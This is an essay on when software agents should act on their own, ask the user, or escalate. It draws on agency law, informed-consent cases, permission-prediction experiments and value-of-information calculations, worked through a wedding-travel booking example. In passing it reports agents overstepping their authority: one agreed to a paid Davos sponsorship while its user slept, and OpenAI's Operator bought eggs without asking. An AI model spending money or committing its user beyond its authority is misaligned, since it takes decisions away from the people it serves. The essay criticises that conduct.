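Heyneman was asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship, and surgeons regularly face decisions while their patients are unconscious. In Mohr v. Williams (1905), Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon, Cornelius Williams, found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on it instead. Her family doctor was in the room and did not object. The Minnesota Supreme Court treated the operation as successful and skilful, but held that it was still a battery because Mohr had not agreed to it. The court accepted that a surgeon may go further on finding an unexpected danger to the patient's life or health. The condition of Mohr's left ear was not such a danger, and Williams could have woken her and asked.

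The North Carolina Supreme Court was more lenient in Kennedy v. Parrott (1956). A surgeon who was removing a woman's appendix found cysts on her ovary and punctured them. She developed a painful inflammation of the veins in her leg, sued, and lost. The court reasoned that before an internal operation, neither doctor nor patient can know exactly what the doctor will find. It concluded that unless the patient has said otherwise, her consent lets the surgeon treat other diseased tissue in the area of the incision when good surgical practice calls for it and nobody with authority to consent is available.

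Both patients were unconscious, but waiting to ask would have been harder on Kennedy than on Mohr, because a surgeon would have had to open Kennedy's abdomen again to treat the cysts. An agent can usually save its work, send a question and continue an hour later, so Mohr's case is normally the better guide for software. Kennedy's case fits an agent that finds a damaged file halfway through moving a database and cannot stop without leaving the system unusable. Even then, the agent should keep the repair within the part of the system that the user asked it to move.

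In an emergency, doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent, on the assumption that almost anyone would want treatment. They lose this permission if they know that the patient would refuse. In Malette v. Shulman, a doctor gave blood transfusions to a badly injured Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing blood. He probably saved her life, but in 1990 the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 against him.

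Commercial law has a similar exception, called agency of necessity, which grew up around ships' captains who had no way to contact the owners of their cargo. Three English cases show how narrow it is:

- In Great Northern Railway v Swaffield (1874), nobody came to collect a horse from the station, so the railway put it in a stable. The owner had to pay the stable's charges.
- In Springer v Great Western Railway (1921), the railway sold a delayed shipment of tomatoes that was going bad. The court held it liable because it could have contacted the owner first.
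- In Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock (1924), London merchants were holding furs for a buyer in Romania, whom they could not reach during the First World War. They sold the furs. The court ruled against them because furs keep, and the merchants could have stored them.

The railway that stabled the horse only kept it safe until its owner could decide. The merchants had a better excuse for not asking than the railway with the tomatoes did, but they had no need to sell. The Restatement has a comparable rule on delegation. Kolt explains that human agents may appoint someone to help them without the principal's agreement if, in an emergency, they cannot reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests.

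These cases imply that an agent whose user doesn't answer should first try any other channel the user has provided and check whether the decision can wait. If waiting would cause a loss, the agent should take the step that commits the user least. It should then promptly report what it did, why it didn't wait, and how and by when the user can reverse it. The comments on Model Rule 1.4 similarly allow a lawyer to act without consulting the client when a decision during a trial can't wait, but require the lawyer to inform the client afterwards.

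Suppose the wedding fares from the earlier example ($1,600 non-refundable and $2,000 refundable) both expire at midnight and the family isn't replying. If the airline offers a free hold, the agent should take it. If there's no hold, it can buy the refundable tickets, which are within the $3,000 budget, and tell the family how to cancel them. But if equally good flights will be on sale tomorrow, it should buy nothing.

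Doing nothing isn't always the cautious choice, because it can also close off an option. This happens if only the non-refundable seats would get the family to the wedding in time. The agent would normally ask about the refund terms, but it can reasonably buy the seats because the family told it to book the trip and the price is within their limit. If the seats cost $3,200, the agent can't buy them. The extra $200 may well be worth paying, but the family ruled it out, and losing a good opportunity is not the kind of emergency that justified stabling the horse. The agent can only keep looking for cheaper seats and trying to reach someone.

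An agent should not treat a user's silence as approval. In Florida v. Nixon (2004), the US Supreme Court let a lawyer concede his client's guilt after he had explained the strategy several times and the client had neither agreed nor objected. But the lawyer knew his client had heard him, while an agent usually can't tell whether a silent user has even seen its message. The court also saw the concession as a strategy open to a lawyer whose client had not objected. Similarly, silence may leave an agent free to use the authority it already has, but it doesn't extend that authority.

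### Does overstepping matter if the result is good?

Mohr and Malette won although the doctors had probably helped them. On this view, someone who decides for you without authority wrongs you even if the decision turns out well. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) gives a reason that applies to agency in general, which is that a human agent is an extension of the principal rather than a substitute. A trustee, by contrast, manages property according to the beneficiaries' best interests. Human agents must follow instructions as they reasonably think the principal would want at the time, so one who ignores the principal's wishes for the principal's own good is not doing the job they were given. DeMott also distinguishes a disloyal act, which betrays the principal, from an ordinary breach of contract, which only disappoints them.

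One could object that users of software care only about results. People don't feel betrayed by a thermostat, and a user who gets a better flight for $20 over budget may simply be grateful. The law gives this objection some support. A principal can ratify an unauthorised act afterwards and keep the benefit. The court in Mohr also allowed a jury to consider the benefit of the operation and the surgeon's good faith when setting damages. The first jury had awarded Mohr $14,322.50, which the trial judge thought excessive, and she received $3,500 after the second trial.

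A principal who can ratify an agent's unauthorized act can also reject it, so the decision stays with the principal. There is also some evidence that people value making decisions apart from the results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz let participants either control a risky project or delegate it to someone else. Participants separately put a price on the gamble each option gave them. Most had kept control even when they valued that gamble less than the one they would have had by delegating. The delegate was another person with different interests, so the experiment shows little about how people feel when software oversteps. It also tested a choice that participants had clearly been offered, not one they might never notice.

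A more practical argument, which does not depend on anyone's feelings, is that a user sets a limit in order to stop thinking about what lies beyond it. If the agent crosses the limit whenever it expects a good result, the user has to check everything again, including the many cases where the agent was right. The agent is also relying on its own judgment of what counts as a good result, and Heyneman's agent may well have judged that a place at Davos was worth the fee. A good result therefore does not excuse crossing an explicit limit. The reply is stronger where the user has said nothing, because implied authority already depends on what the user would reasonably want.

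### What can agency law do for software?

Legal scholars mostly agree that these rules describe the right behaviour better than they produce it. Kolt examines incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the three ways principals usually keep human agents in line. A software agent has no salary to lose and does not fear prison or disgrace. Designing one to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty exists to prevent. Monitoring is hard because software agents act quickly and in great numbers. Kolt adds that human agents mostly go wrong because of their motives, whereas software often goes wrong because it isn't competent at the task.

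The duty to pass on facts is also harder to apply to AI agents. Section 8.11 depends on what the human agent knows or should know, but Kolt points out that researchers still cannot reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. Kolt sees more promise in training agents to be uncertain about their users' goals, since such agents are more likely to ask for clarification.

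Desai and Riedl are more optimistic, because they treat agency law as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid, and leave the methods to engineers. In some respects software can do better than a person. A developer can require it to report certain facts and leave it little room to disobey, and a shop's or bank's systems can refuse any transaction that lacks the right credentials. A spending cap in the payment system would have stopped the Davos sponsorship whatever the agent believed about its authority. But such controls can enforce only limits that someone has written down, and can't determine whether a purchase is incidental to the task.

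For those cases, Desai and Riedl call for research on when an agent should clarify its authority at the start and when it should ask for confirmation just before acting. Their example is OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent that was supposed to ask before any significant or irreversible action. It spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery and fees, and the *Washington Post* reporter testing it said it had not consulted him. The loss was small, and his credit card company alerted him to the charge, but whether to spend the money was his decision.

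It is also unclear whom the agent works for. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that software cannot be an agent in the legal sense, since it cannot make agreements, own property or bear liability. An agent takes instructions from the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds a product on it and the user, and the developer's instructions can override the user's. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks agency law lacks adequate tools for the hidden principals behind an agent, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it. Until the law is adapted, a user may not be able to hold anyone to the duties in the Restatement.

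The user may still have to honour deals the agent made without authority. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be bound by a human agent's unauthorised act if something the principal did led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had authority. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that this doctrine decides many cases. How it applies to software is less settled, but a merchant who receives an order with the user's name and card cannot tell that the user told the agent to wait. The agent therefore has a strong reason to check its authority before it acts, while the user can still refuse.

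### The message to the host

The message to the host has the lowest stakes of the five choices in the wedding errand. It costs nothing, most hosts would be glad to know when their guests arrive, and few travellers would think it important. An agent that considered only the stakes would send it without asking.

But the family did not authorise a message to the host. They asked for a trip, and the agent can book the whole trip without writing to the host. Giving the hotel an arrival time is different, because hotels often need it for the reservation. In writing to the host, the agent would also be speaking for the family to someone they know, about plans they may not have settled. They might be arriving early to surprise a relative, or not yet have told the host that they are bringing the children. The agent can't rule out either possibility from the booking details, and it can't take the message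 back.

So the agent should leave the message unsent, but it doesn't need to interrupt anyone. It can put a draft below the finished itinerary for the family to send, change or ignore. If they had asked the agent to "sort out everything for the wedding" and forwarded an invitation that requests arrival times, replying would be incidental to the task, so the agent could send the message and mention it in its report.

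## Should the test be what most people care about or what this user cares about?

In the wedding errand, one suitable flight leaves on a Saturday. Most travellers would look at its price and arrival time and ignore the day. A family that keeps the Jewish Sabbath, which runs from Friday evening to Saturday night, would refuse it whatever the fare. Whether the agent should ask depends on whether it applies the reasonable-person standard, which is based on an ordinary traveller's reaction, or the individual standard, which is based on this family's.

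Developers can apply the reasonable-person standard to someone they know nothing about. They can list the choices it covers, test whether the agent asks about them, and tell users what to expect. The individual standard fits better with the reason for asking, because if a decision belongs to the user, it shouldn't matter whether other people would decide it on the same grounds. Montgomery requires doctors to satisfy both standards, but courts in Oklahoma and Canada have had to choose between them.

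### Two answers from the courts

A patient who sues over an undisclosed risk must show that knowing about it would have changed their decision to have the operation, since otherwise they would have suffered the same injury. A court can ask what this patient would have decided or what a reasonable patient would have decided.

Norma Jo Scott signed a routine consent form before a surgeon removed her uterus to treat fibroid tumours. Afterwards urine leaked from her bladder into her vagina, and a urologist needed three operations to correct it. Scott sued, claiming she would have refused the surgery if she had known the risks and alternatives. In *Scott v. Bradford* (1979), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that a risk is material if it would likely affect the patient's decision, and that the jury must decide whether this patient would have refused.

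The judges rejected the part of Canterbury that let patients win only if a reasonable patient would have refused. They objected that this rule took the right to decide from anyone who would have turned down an operation most people accept. Four of the nine judges would have followed Canterbury on this point. Scott herself lost, because the court imposed the new duty only for later cases and thought the jury's instructions adequate. The court was still building on her case in *Allen v Harrison* (2016), which starts from the same premise that each person is "his own master."

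The Supreme Court of Canada took a middle course in Reibl v. Hughes (1980), asking what a reasonable person in the patient's position would have done. John Reibl had a massive stroke during an operation to clear an artery. He was about eighteen months away from earning a lifetime pension, and he testified that he would have delayed the operation until then if he had understood the danger. Chief Justice Laskin, as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, considered the pension relevant. He also considered it relevant that Reibl had no neurological deficit and faced no emergency, and that the operation carried a grave immediate risk, while a stroke without it lay at some unknown time in the future. A reasonable person with no pension at stake might have had less reason to wait.

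In *Arndt v. Smith* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada gave this imaginary reasonable person the patient's "reasonable beliefs, fears, desires and expectations." If a patient asks before nose surgery whether it could affect the sense of smell, the court will assume a reasonable person with the same worry. But if a patient would have refused treatment only because they believed a temporary rash was a sign of evil spirits, the court will disregard that belief, because doctors should not be liable for decisions they could not predict.

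### Does the fear of hindsight apply to an agent?

Laskin rejected a purely individual test mainly because patients testify after they have been hurt. He agreed with a law review article that such a test exposes doctors to a patient's "hindsight and bitterness", and added that a patient who is suing is unlikely to admit that he would have agreed to the surgery. The judges in Arndt pointed out that even an honest patient can only give an opinion about a situation that never arose, and that the injury will influence that opinion. But Laskin also worried that under a purely objective test, a court might conclude that any reasonable person would have followed a surgeon's medically sound recommendation, which would return the decision to the doctors.

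Arndt shows the problem. Carole Arndt caught chickenpox while pregnant, and her daughter was born with disabilities. Arndt testified that she would have ended the pregnancy if her doctor, Margaret Smith, had properly explained the risk. But the risk was very small, and Arndt had wanted a child and was sceptical of mainstream medicine. The majority concluded that a reasonable person in her position would have continued the pregnancy. Justice McLachlin reached the same result by asking what Arndt herself would have done, and checking her testimony against evidence of her circumstances and attitudes at the time.

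The Oklahoma judges had a simpler reply to the worry about hindsight. They said that a doctor who adequately informs every patient has nothing to fear from it. This reply suits an agent even better, because the agent makes its judgment before it buys anything, when the user has no injury to resent and no damages to win. It can ask whether the family would fly on a Saturday, and the answer will be the user's actual decision rather than a later reconstruction of it. The strongest argument against using the individual standard in court therefore has little force while the agent is still deciding whether to ask.

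Hindsight also affects how people judge the agent afterwards. A user who loses $1,600 on a non-refundable fare will probably feel that the agent should have asked about it, while one whose trip went well may never think about the refund terms. If a developer trains an agent on complaints, it may learn to ask about whatever last went wrong. McLachlin's method helps correct for this because it is based on what the evidence showed at the time of the choice.

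An agent that can ask questions still has to decide which ones to ask, so it must first guess which of hundreds of small choices might matter to this user.

### Whose values does the reasonable person have?

Critics argue that the reasonable person, though supposed to be nobody in particular, tends to have the values of whichever group dominates the institution applying the test. In Ellison v. Brady, a 1991 sexual harassment case, an American appeals court judged a man's conduct from the perspective of a reasonable woman because it thought a standard that ignored sex would tend to overlook women's experiences. The Saturday flight raises the same difficulty, because what an ordinary traveller would want to know depends on which population defines "ordinary". An ordinary traveller in an Orthodox neighbourhood of Jerusalem would want to know the day of departure before anything else, while one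 in most of the United States wouldn't think to ask.

Canada's version of the test partly answers this objection, because the reasonable person has the patient's own concerns. But a judge still decides which concerns are reasonable, and is more likely to find a belief irrational if it is unfamiliar. This is a risk in the evil-spirits example, because some people sincerely hold beliefs of that kind as part of their religion.

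An agent has little need for this filter. The Canadian court used it to limit the damages doctors must pay, and damages aren't at stake when an agent asks about a Saturday flight. Even in medicine, the filter doesn't apply once a patient has plainly refused something. The Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing blood won her case without having to persuade a court that her belief was reasonable. If a user says that the family will not fly on a Saturday, the agent should treat this as settled, whatever the reason.

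### What would the agent have to know about Saturday?

Under the reasonable-person standard alone, the agent could book the Saturday flight without asking. Montgomery's individual standard would require it to ask if it knows or should know that the day matters to this family, which depends on what evidence it has.

If the user has mentioned keeping the Sabbath, the agent doesn't need to ask. It should exclude Saturday flights that leave before nightfall and Friday flights that land after sunset. An agent that had recorded only "no Saturdays" could miss the Friday flights. If the agent checks the family calendar for dates and finds every Saturday blocked out, it doesn't know why, but it should realise that the day may matter.

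Past bookings are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose that 2 percent of an agent's users never fly on Saturdays for religious reasons, and that everyone else's flights are spread evenly across the week. One user has taken 20 flights, none of them on a Saturday. A user with no objection to Saturdays would produce this record with a probability of (6/7)²⁰, or about 4.6 percent. By Bayes' theorem, which combines this evidence with how common such users are to begin with, the probability that this user objects to Saturday flights is

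0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.046) ≈ 31%.

With only five past flights, it would be about 4 percent. Both figures are probably too high because the calculation ignores people who travel for work, who also avoid Saturdays.

A 31 percent chance is far too low for the agent to rule out Saturday flights on the family's behalf. It may still be high enough to justify a question, since the agent needs much less confidence to ask about a preference than to act on it. The agent can ask "Is it all right to travel on a Saturday?" without guessing anyone's religion. The same question would also suit a nurse with a weekend shift, and the family can answer it without giving a reason.

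### How well can other people guess?

Relatives know far more about a person than a booking history shows, but they still often mispredict what that person would choose. When patients are too ill to decide for themselves, doctors ask a surrogate, who is a relative or another chosen person, to decide as the patient would have. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' own answers about hypothetical treatments, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

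That figure describes decisions near the end of life, which are unusually hard to imagine, so people may predict each other's travel preferences more accurately. But the result casts doubt on the idea that knowing someone well is enough to predict their choices. It also suggests that a general conversation about someone's values may not reveal what they would choose in a specific case.

Doctors can be wrong even about patients as a group. *Patients' Preferences Matter* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites a 2010 study by Lee and colleagues about breast cancer. Doctors believed that 71 percent of patients considered keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7 percent did. Doctors also believed that 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy made living as long as possible a top priority, but 59 percent did.

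People usually cite these figures to show that doctors should pay attention to individual patients. The figures count at least as strongly against the reasonable-person standard, because the doctors were wrong about what most patients wanted. A developer who writes down what "any reasonable traveller" would care about, without asking travellers, could make the same mistake.

You can't tell what someone will choose even from an accurate figure about priorities. In *Which eligible breast conservation patients choose mastectomy* (2011), 44 of 125 women who could have kept the breast chose to have it removed, and nearly all of them understood that survival was equally likely either way. Most of the women kept the breast, even though very few patients in the earlier figures called this a top priority. The women's choices were associated with how much they valued removing the breast for peace of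 mind, avoiding radiation, and keeping the breast. An agent would probably learn more from a few direct questions about such values than from the user's age or medical history.

Some researchers hope that software can predict a patient's wishes better than relatives do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) explored basing such predictions on the known preferences of similar people. In a survey about such a predictor, most respondents liked the idea, but 15.2 percent did not want it used for them. In 2018, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared using it to convicting a defendant solely on statistics about people like him, and argued that anyone troubled by the conviction should be troubled by the predictor too. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded to such criticism by proposing a personalised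 predictor, a language model trained further on the patient's own material, such as earlier treatment decisions.

A personalised predictor at least uses evidence about the right person, but the patient still hasn't made the decision. This matters less when the patient is unconscious, because someone else has to decide anyway. It matters much more for an agent, whose user can usually reply to a message.

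### Predicting what users will allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this kind of prediction on users of AI agents. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant through a website. Participants answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share their data with a tool, such as a Social Security number with a tax program. The options were to always share the data, share it this time and ask again, withhold it this time and ask again, or never share it.

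The predictor combines the user's own choices with other people's. A language model reads the user's earlier decisions and a short description of the user, including age range, education and attitudes to privacy and AI. A separate program uses collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. Its table has a row for each user and a column for each type of data in each context. Most cells are empty because nobody answers every question.

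To fill in a missing cell, the program represents every user and every request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours in the table, so that people who have made similar choices end up with similar lists. It then multiplies the user's list by the request's list, entry by entry, and adds up the results to score how likely this user is to agree. Wu and colleagues keep only the most confident predictions, which cover about 35 percent of the requests, and give them to the language model as extra examples. The model therefore bases its answer on both what the user has done and what similar users would probably do.

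Accuracy rose as the language model saw more of the user's own decisions:

| Earlier queries by this user | Correct predictions | Refusals mistaken for permission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Including a participant's first few decisions raised the model's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Without that history, the model was slightly less accurate than a program that always predicted "yes", which would have been right 69.3 percent of the time because participants had agreed to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the data. The model did catch about 69 percent of the refusals, while the simpler program would have caught none. Still, demographic details and stated attitudes alone gave the model rather little information about an individual.

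Other people's choices also added little once the language model had the user's own. The model was right 84.4 percent of the time without the collaborative filtering and 85.1 percent with it. Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4 percent by accepting only the model's most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9 percent of requests, so the user would still have to decide the rest.

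The model was most accurate where little was at stake. It correctly predicted every decision about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 75.9 percent of those about travel itineraries and 59.1 percent of those about payment details. In most of its mistakes about payment details, it predicted that the user would refuse a request the user would have allowed. Such a mistake would lead only to an unnecessary question if the agent asked whenever the model predicted a refusal, but an agent that simply followed the prediction would be unable to buy the tickets.

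The more serious limitation for escalation is that Wu and colleagues trained and tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, and left out every answer in which the participant wanted the assistant to ask again. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8 percent of the data and "never" for 10.7 percent, so they wanted to be asked again about more than half of it. The experiment shows that software can often predict people's permanent decisions, but not that it can recognise which decisions they want to keep making.

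### What the individual standard costs

An agent that tries to meet the individual standard needs to know a lot about its user. To discover that a family keeps the Sabbath, it might read email from a synagogue or notice orders for kosher meals. European data protection law gives special protection to information about religion, and the family only asked the agent for plane tickets. A file on the family's beliefs could leak, or the agent's developer could use it to sell things. The agent can reasonably use what it comes across while doing the task, but it shouldn't search the inbox for signs of religion when one neutral question would be enough.

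Past behaviour can also be a poor record of values. In 5 of the 20 questions, Wu and colleagues had the assistant request data the tool did not need. When participants wrongly believed this data was necessary, they shared it 78.2 percent of the time. A predictor trained on these answers would overestimate their willingness to share, because they had only misunderstood what the tool required. Similarly, someone who has always bought non-refundable tickets may prefer a low price, or may never have noticed that another fare existed.

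Medical trials offer some evidence of how much people's choices can change when they are better informed. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley et al., 2012) describes a British randomised trial in which women with abnormal menstrual bleeding used a decision aid and discussed their preferences in an interview. The rate of surgery fell from 48 to 38 percent. In a Canadian trial of a decision aid for heart disease, the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery fell from 75 to 58 percent. An agent that had learned these patients' preferences from their choices before they were well informed would have been wrong about many of them.

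Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to information. A couple who used to take the cheapest overnight flight may want a different one once they have a baby. Sudore and Fried (2010) argue in *Redefining the "Planning" in Advance Care Planning* that planning for serious illness should mainly prepare patients and their families to make good decisions when the time comes, rather than have patients make those decisions years ahead. An agent could follow this advice by using an old preference to prepare a question, for example by listing the refundable fare first, and letting the user choose.

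Some people are subject to more of these errors than others. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the predictor averaged 97.6 percent accuracy for the fifth of participants it predicted best, but only 69.7 percent for the fifth it predicted worst. It was right 49 percent of the time about one person, who readily shared data about travel, health and the home but not about shopping, finance or social life. When the collaborative filtering produced a wrong answer, the language model tended to follow it. So an agent that supposedly applies an individual standard can still assign the majority's preferences to an unusual user, which is also what critics object to in the reasonable person standard.

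### A common floor

The two standards can be combined so that each offsets some of the other's weaknesses. The agent starts with a set of choices that it raises with every user because a reasonable person would want to make them. It can add to this set based on what it learns about a particular user, but it removes a choice only if that user tells it not to ask.

Additions and removals need different rules because mistakes in them have different effects. If the agent wrongly suspects that the family avoids Saturdays, it asks one unnecessary question, and the family can correct it. But if it wrongly infers that the family doesn't mind giving passport numbers to resellers, it sends the numbers without asking, and the family may never learn that it had a choice. Mulley and colleagues call the medical version a "silent misdiagnosis", because patients given a treatment they would have refused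 often don't realise that anyone made a mistake.

One objection is that good assistants learn what not to ask. A secretary who has booked someone's travel for ten years doesn't check every fare. Much of what a secretary learns, such as a preferred seat, would never be on the floor, so the agent is free to learn it too. For choices that are on the floor, the agent can use what it has learned to suggest that it stop asking. After the family has accepted non-refundable fares on three trips, the agent might ask whether to stop checking with them about fares under $200. If they agree, they have set a standing rule themselves, but if they ignore the suggestion, the agent should keep asking.

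This approach makes the agent ask more often than a good predictor would, because the agent must ask every question on the floor, however confident it is of the answer. The extra questions may not be worthwhile for low-stakes data, which is a reason to keep the floor short. It is a weaker reason to let the agent shorten the floor itself, because the choices where mistakes matter most, such as those about payment details, are among the ones it predicts worst.

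A developer's intuition is a bad basis for the floor. Surveys of users would be better, provided that developers look at how much people disagree as well as at the average answer. In the data from Wu and colleagues, permissions for music listening history had a standard deviation of 0.125, which for yes-or-no answers means that about 98 percent of people gave the same answer. For passport documents it was 0.485, a split of about 62 to 38. Predicting the majority's answer for everyone would be wrong for more than a third of users, so the floor should include passport documents. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that a predictor might leave out the types of data on which people differ most.

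A survey-based list of decisions that agents must always escalate would leave out Saturday flights, because nearly everyone would agree that the day doesn't matter. The day is decisive for a few users, but an agent has to know something about them to recognize this, and a new user's agent may know nothing. An open question at the start of the task, such as "Are there any days or times you can't travel?", would cover most of these cases without a profile and would also reveal needs that the developer never thought of.

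If the agent skipped that question, it can still give the family a chance to object. It already has to ask about the non-refundable fare, so it can include "the 2 pm flight on Saturday" in the same message, and someone who keeps the Sabbath will notice the conflict before the agent pays.

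## When is a question worth the interruption?

Adding "on Saturday" to a message that the agent has to send anyway takes the family almost no extra effort. A separate message would interrupt someone and might hold up the booking, so even a question about something the family cares about may not be worth asking. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, offers a way to weigh the interruption and delay against the mistakes that asking would prevent.

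### A rule for a single choice

Suppose the agent has picked an option, and the probability that the user wants that option is p. If the agent acts and is wrong, the user loses c_w. If it asks, the user loses c_a in time and attention, but the agent then does the right thing. Acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average, while asking costs c_a whatever the answer. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × c_w > c_a, or equivalently p < 1 − c_a/c_w.

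*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold gives a lower expected loss, provided the agent estimates p accurately. The threshold depends only on how many times worse a mistake is than a question. If a mistake is four times as bad as a question, the agent should ask when it is less than 75 percent sure, and if a mistake is a hundred times as bad, when it is less than 99 percent sure.

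Two choices from the wedding trip show the difference:

| | Non-refundable fare | Seat row |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent's choice is right (p) | 90% | 80% |
| Cost of a wrong choice (c_w) | $600 | $10 |
| Expected cost of acting | $60 | $2 |
| Cost of asking (c_a) | $5 | $5 |
| Agent should ask if p is below | 99.2% | 50% |

The agent should ask about the fare and pick the seats itself, even though it is more confident about the fare. The $600 is less than the $1,600 ticket price because a family that wanted a refundable fare may still travel.

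The rule is sensitive to overconfidence. An agent that puts p at 0.995 for the fare thinks acting costs only $3 on average, so it buys without asking. The true expected cost is $60, so skipping the $5 question costs the family $55 on average. Underconfidence is also wasteful, but less so in this example. An agent that puts p at 0.4 for the seats asks a $5 question to avoid an expected loss of $2. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and most of the models they tested overrated their own accuracy. High stakes make this worse because they push the threshold towards 100 percent, where an agent has to distinguish a 99 percent chance of being right from a 99.5 percent chance.

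The rule also assumes that the user answers correctly. If the user is right only with probability r, asking prevents fewer mistakes, and the agent should ask when (r − p) × c_w > c_a. A coding agent that is 90 percent sure which database setting is safe gains nothing by asking someone who would only guess. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar conclusion from research on "learning to defer", that the best policy for handing cases to a human depends on how well the human would do as well as how uncertain the model is. Users normally know their own preferences best, but even then they answer less reliably after many questions.

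The burden of asking is harder to measure than a fare. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) starts from the number of questions and adds penalties for questions that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided. It then multiplies the total by a weight for how much task success the user would give up to avoid one unit of this burden. By this measure, a short question with two prices in it is less of a burden than a long one that makes the family look up the refund terms.

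### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Programmers were weighing these costs long before language models. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wants the appointment and another for when the user doesn't, then chose the option with the highest average. Suppose the values are:

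| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the program should do nothing if the probability is below 37.5 percent, fill in the appointment if it is above about 78 percent, and ask in between. These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted question is worth only 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to between 50 and 71 percent. Horvitz also found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready for the calendar, so LookOut timed its offers by message length.

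LookOut had one question to ask, but an agent usually has many. The value of information is how much an answer would improve the agent's decision on average:

VoI(question) = expected value of the best act after the answer − value of the best act now.

The agent should ask a question only if the expected loss that the answer would prevent outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. If choosing between two fares without asking has an expected loss of $60, then "Which of these two fares do you want?" is worth $60, because the answer removes the whole expected loss.

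A less direct question can be worth much less. Suppose the agent asks "Are your plans firm?" and 80 percent of families say yes, of whom 2 percent want the refundable fare. Of the 20 percent who say no, 42 percent want it, and buying it for a family that doesn't wastes $400. After a yes, the agent buys the cheap fare, with an expected loss of 0.02 × $600 = $12. After a no, it switches to the refundable fare, with an expected loss of 0.58 × $400 = $232. The average is 0.8 × $12 + 0.2 × $232 = $56, only $4 less than the expected loss without asking, so the question isn't worth $5 even though the agent learns a lot about the family's plans.

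Several researchers prefer the value of information to information gain, because information gain measures only how much an answer reduces uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that an assistant choosing questions by the value of information completed more tasks with fewer questions than one choosing by information gain. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each decision in a test into an optimisation problem, so that a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best choice. Outside a test, the agent has to estimate this value.

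### Can a language model estimate what an answer is worth?

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models make these estimates. The model first assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. It then takes a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, predicts how likely each answer is, and re-estimates the probabilities as if the user had given that answer. The program computes the value of each question and subtracts a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the best question, updates the probabilities using the user's answer, and repeats until no remaining question is worth more than the penalty.

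Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four settings:

- guessing which of 100 animals someone has in mind, for a reward of 1
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10
- predicting which of three flights a traveller would prefer, given five earlier choices
- buying a product online after the researchers had removed details such as size or colour from the request

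They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. By their count, the method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the alternatives to each task and cost. On the flight task with GPT-4.1, the method scored 0.36 with an average of 1.5 questions, while a fixed schedule needed four to match that. The method did worse in the guessing and diagnosis games with GPT-4.1 at the lowest cost, where a fixed schedule of up to 20 questions scored 14.40 against the method's 14.14.

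It also did worse when questions carried a high penalty, as Gemini's results on those two games show. The score combines ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20 before subtracting the penalties for questions.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (90% confidence) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (5 questions) |
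| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (no questions) |

When each question carried a penalty of 0.20, the agent could have scored about zero by asking nothing. It kept asking questions that weren't worth the penalty, probably because the model overestimated how much the answers would help. The model's probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals. The formula works only as well as these estimates, and errors in them matter most when the user's time is valuable.

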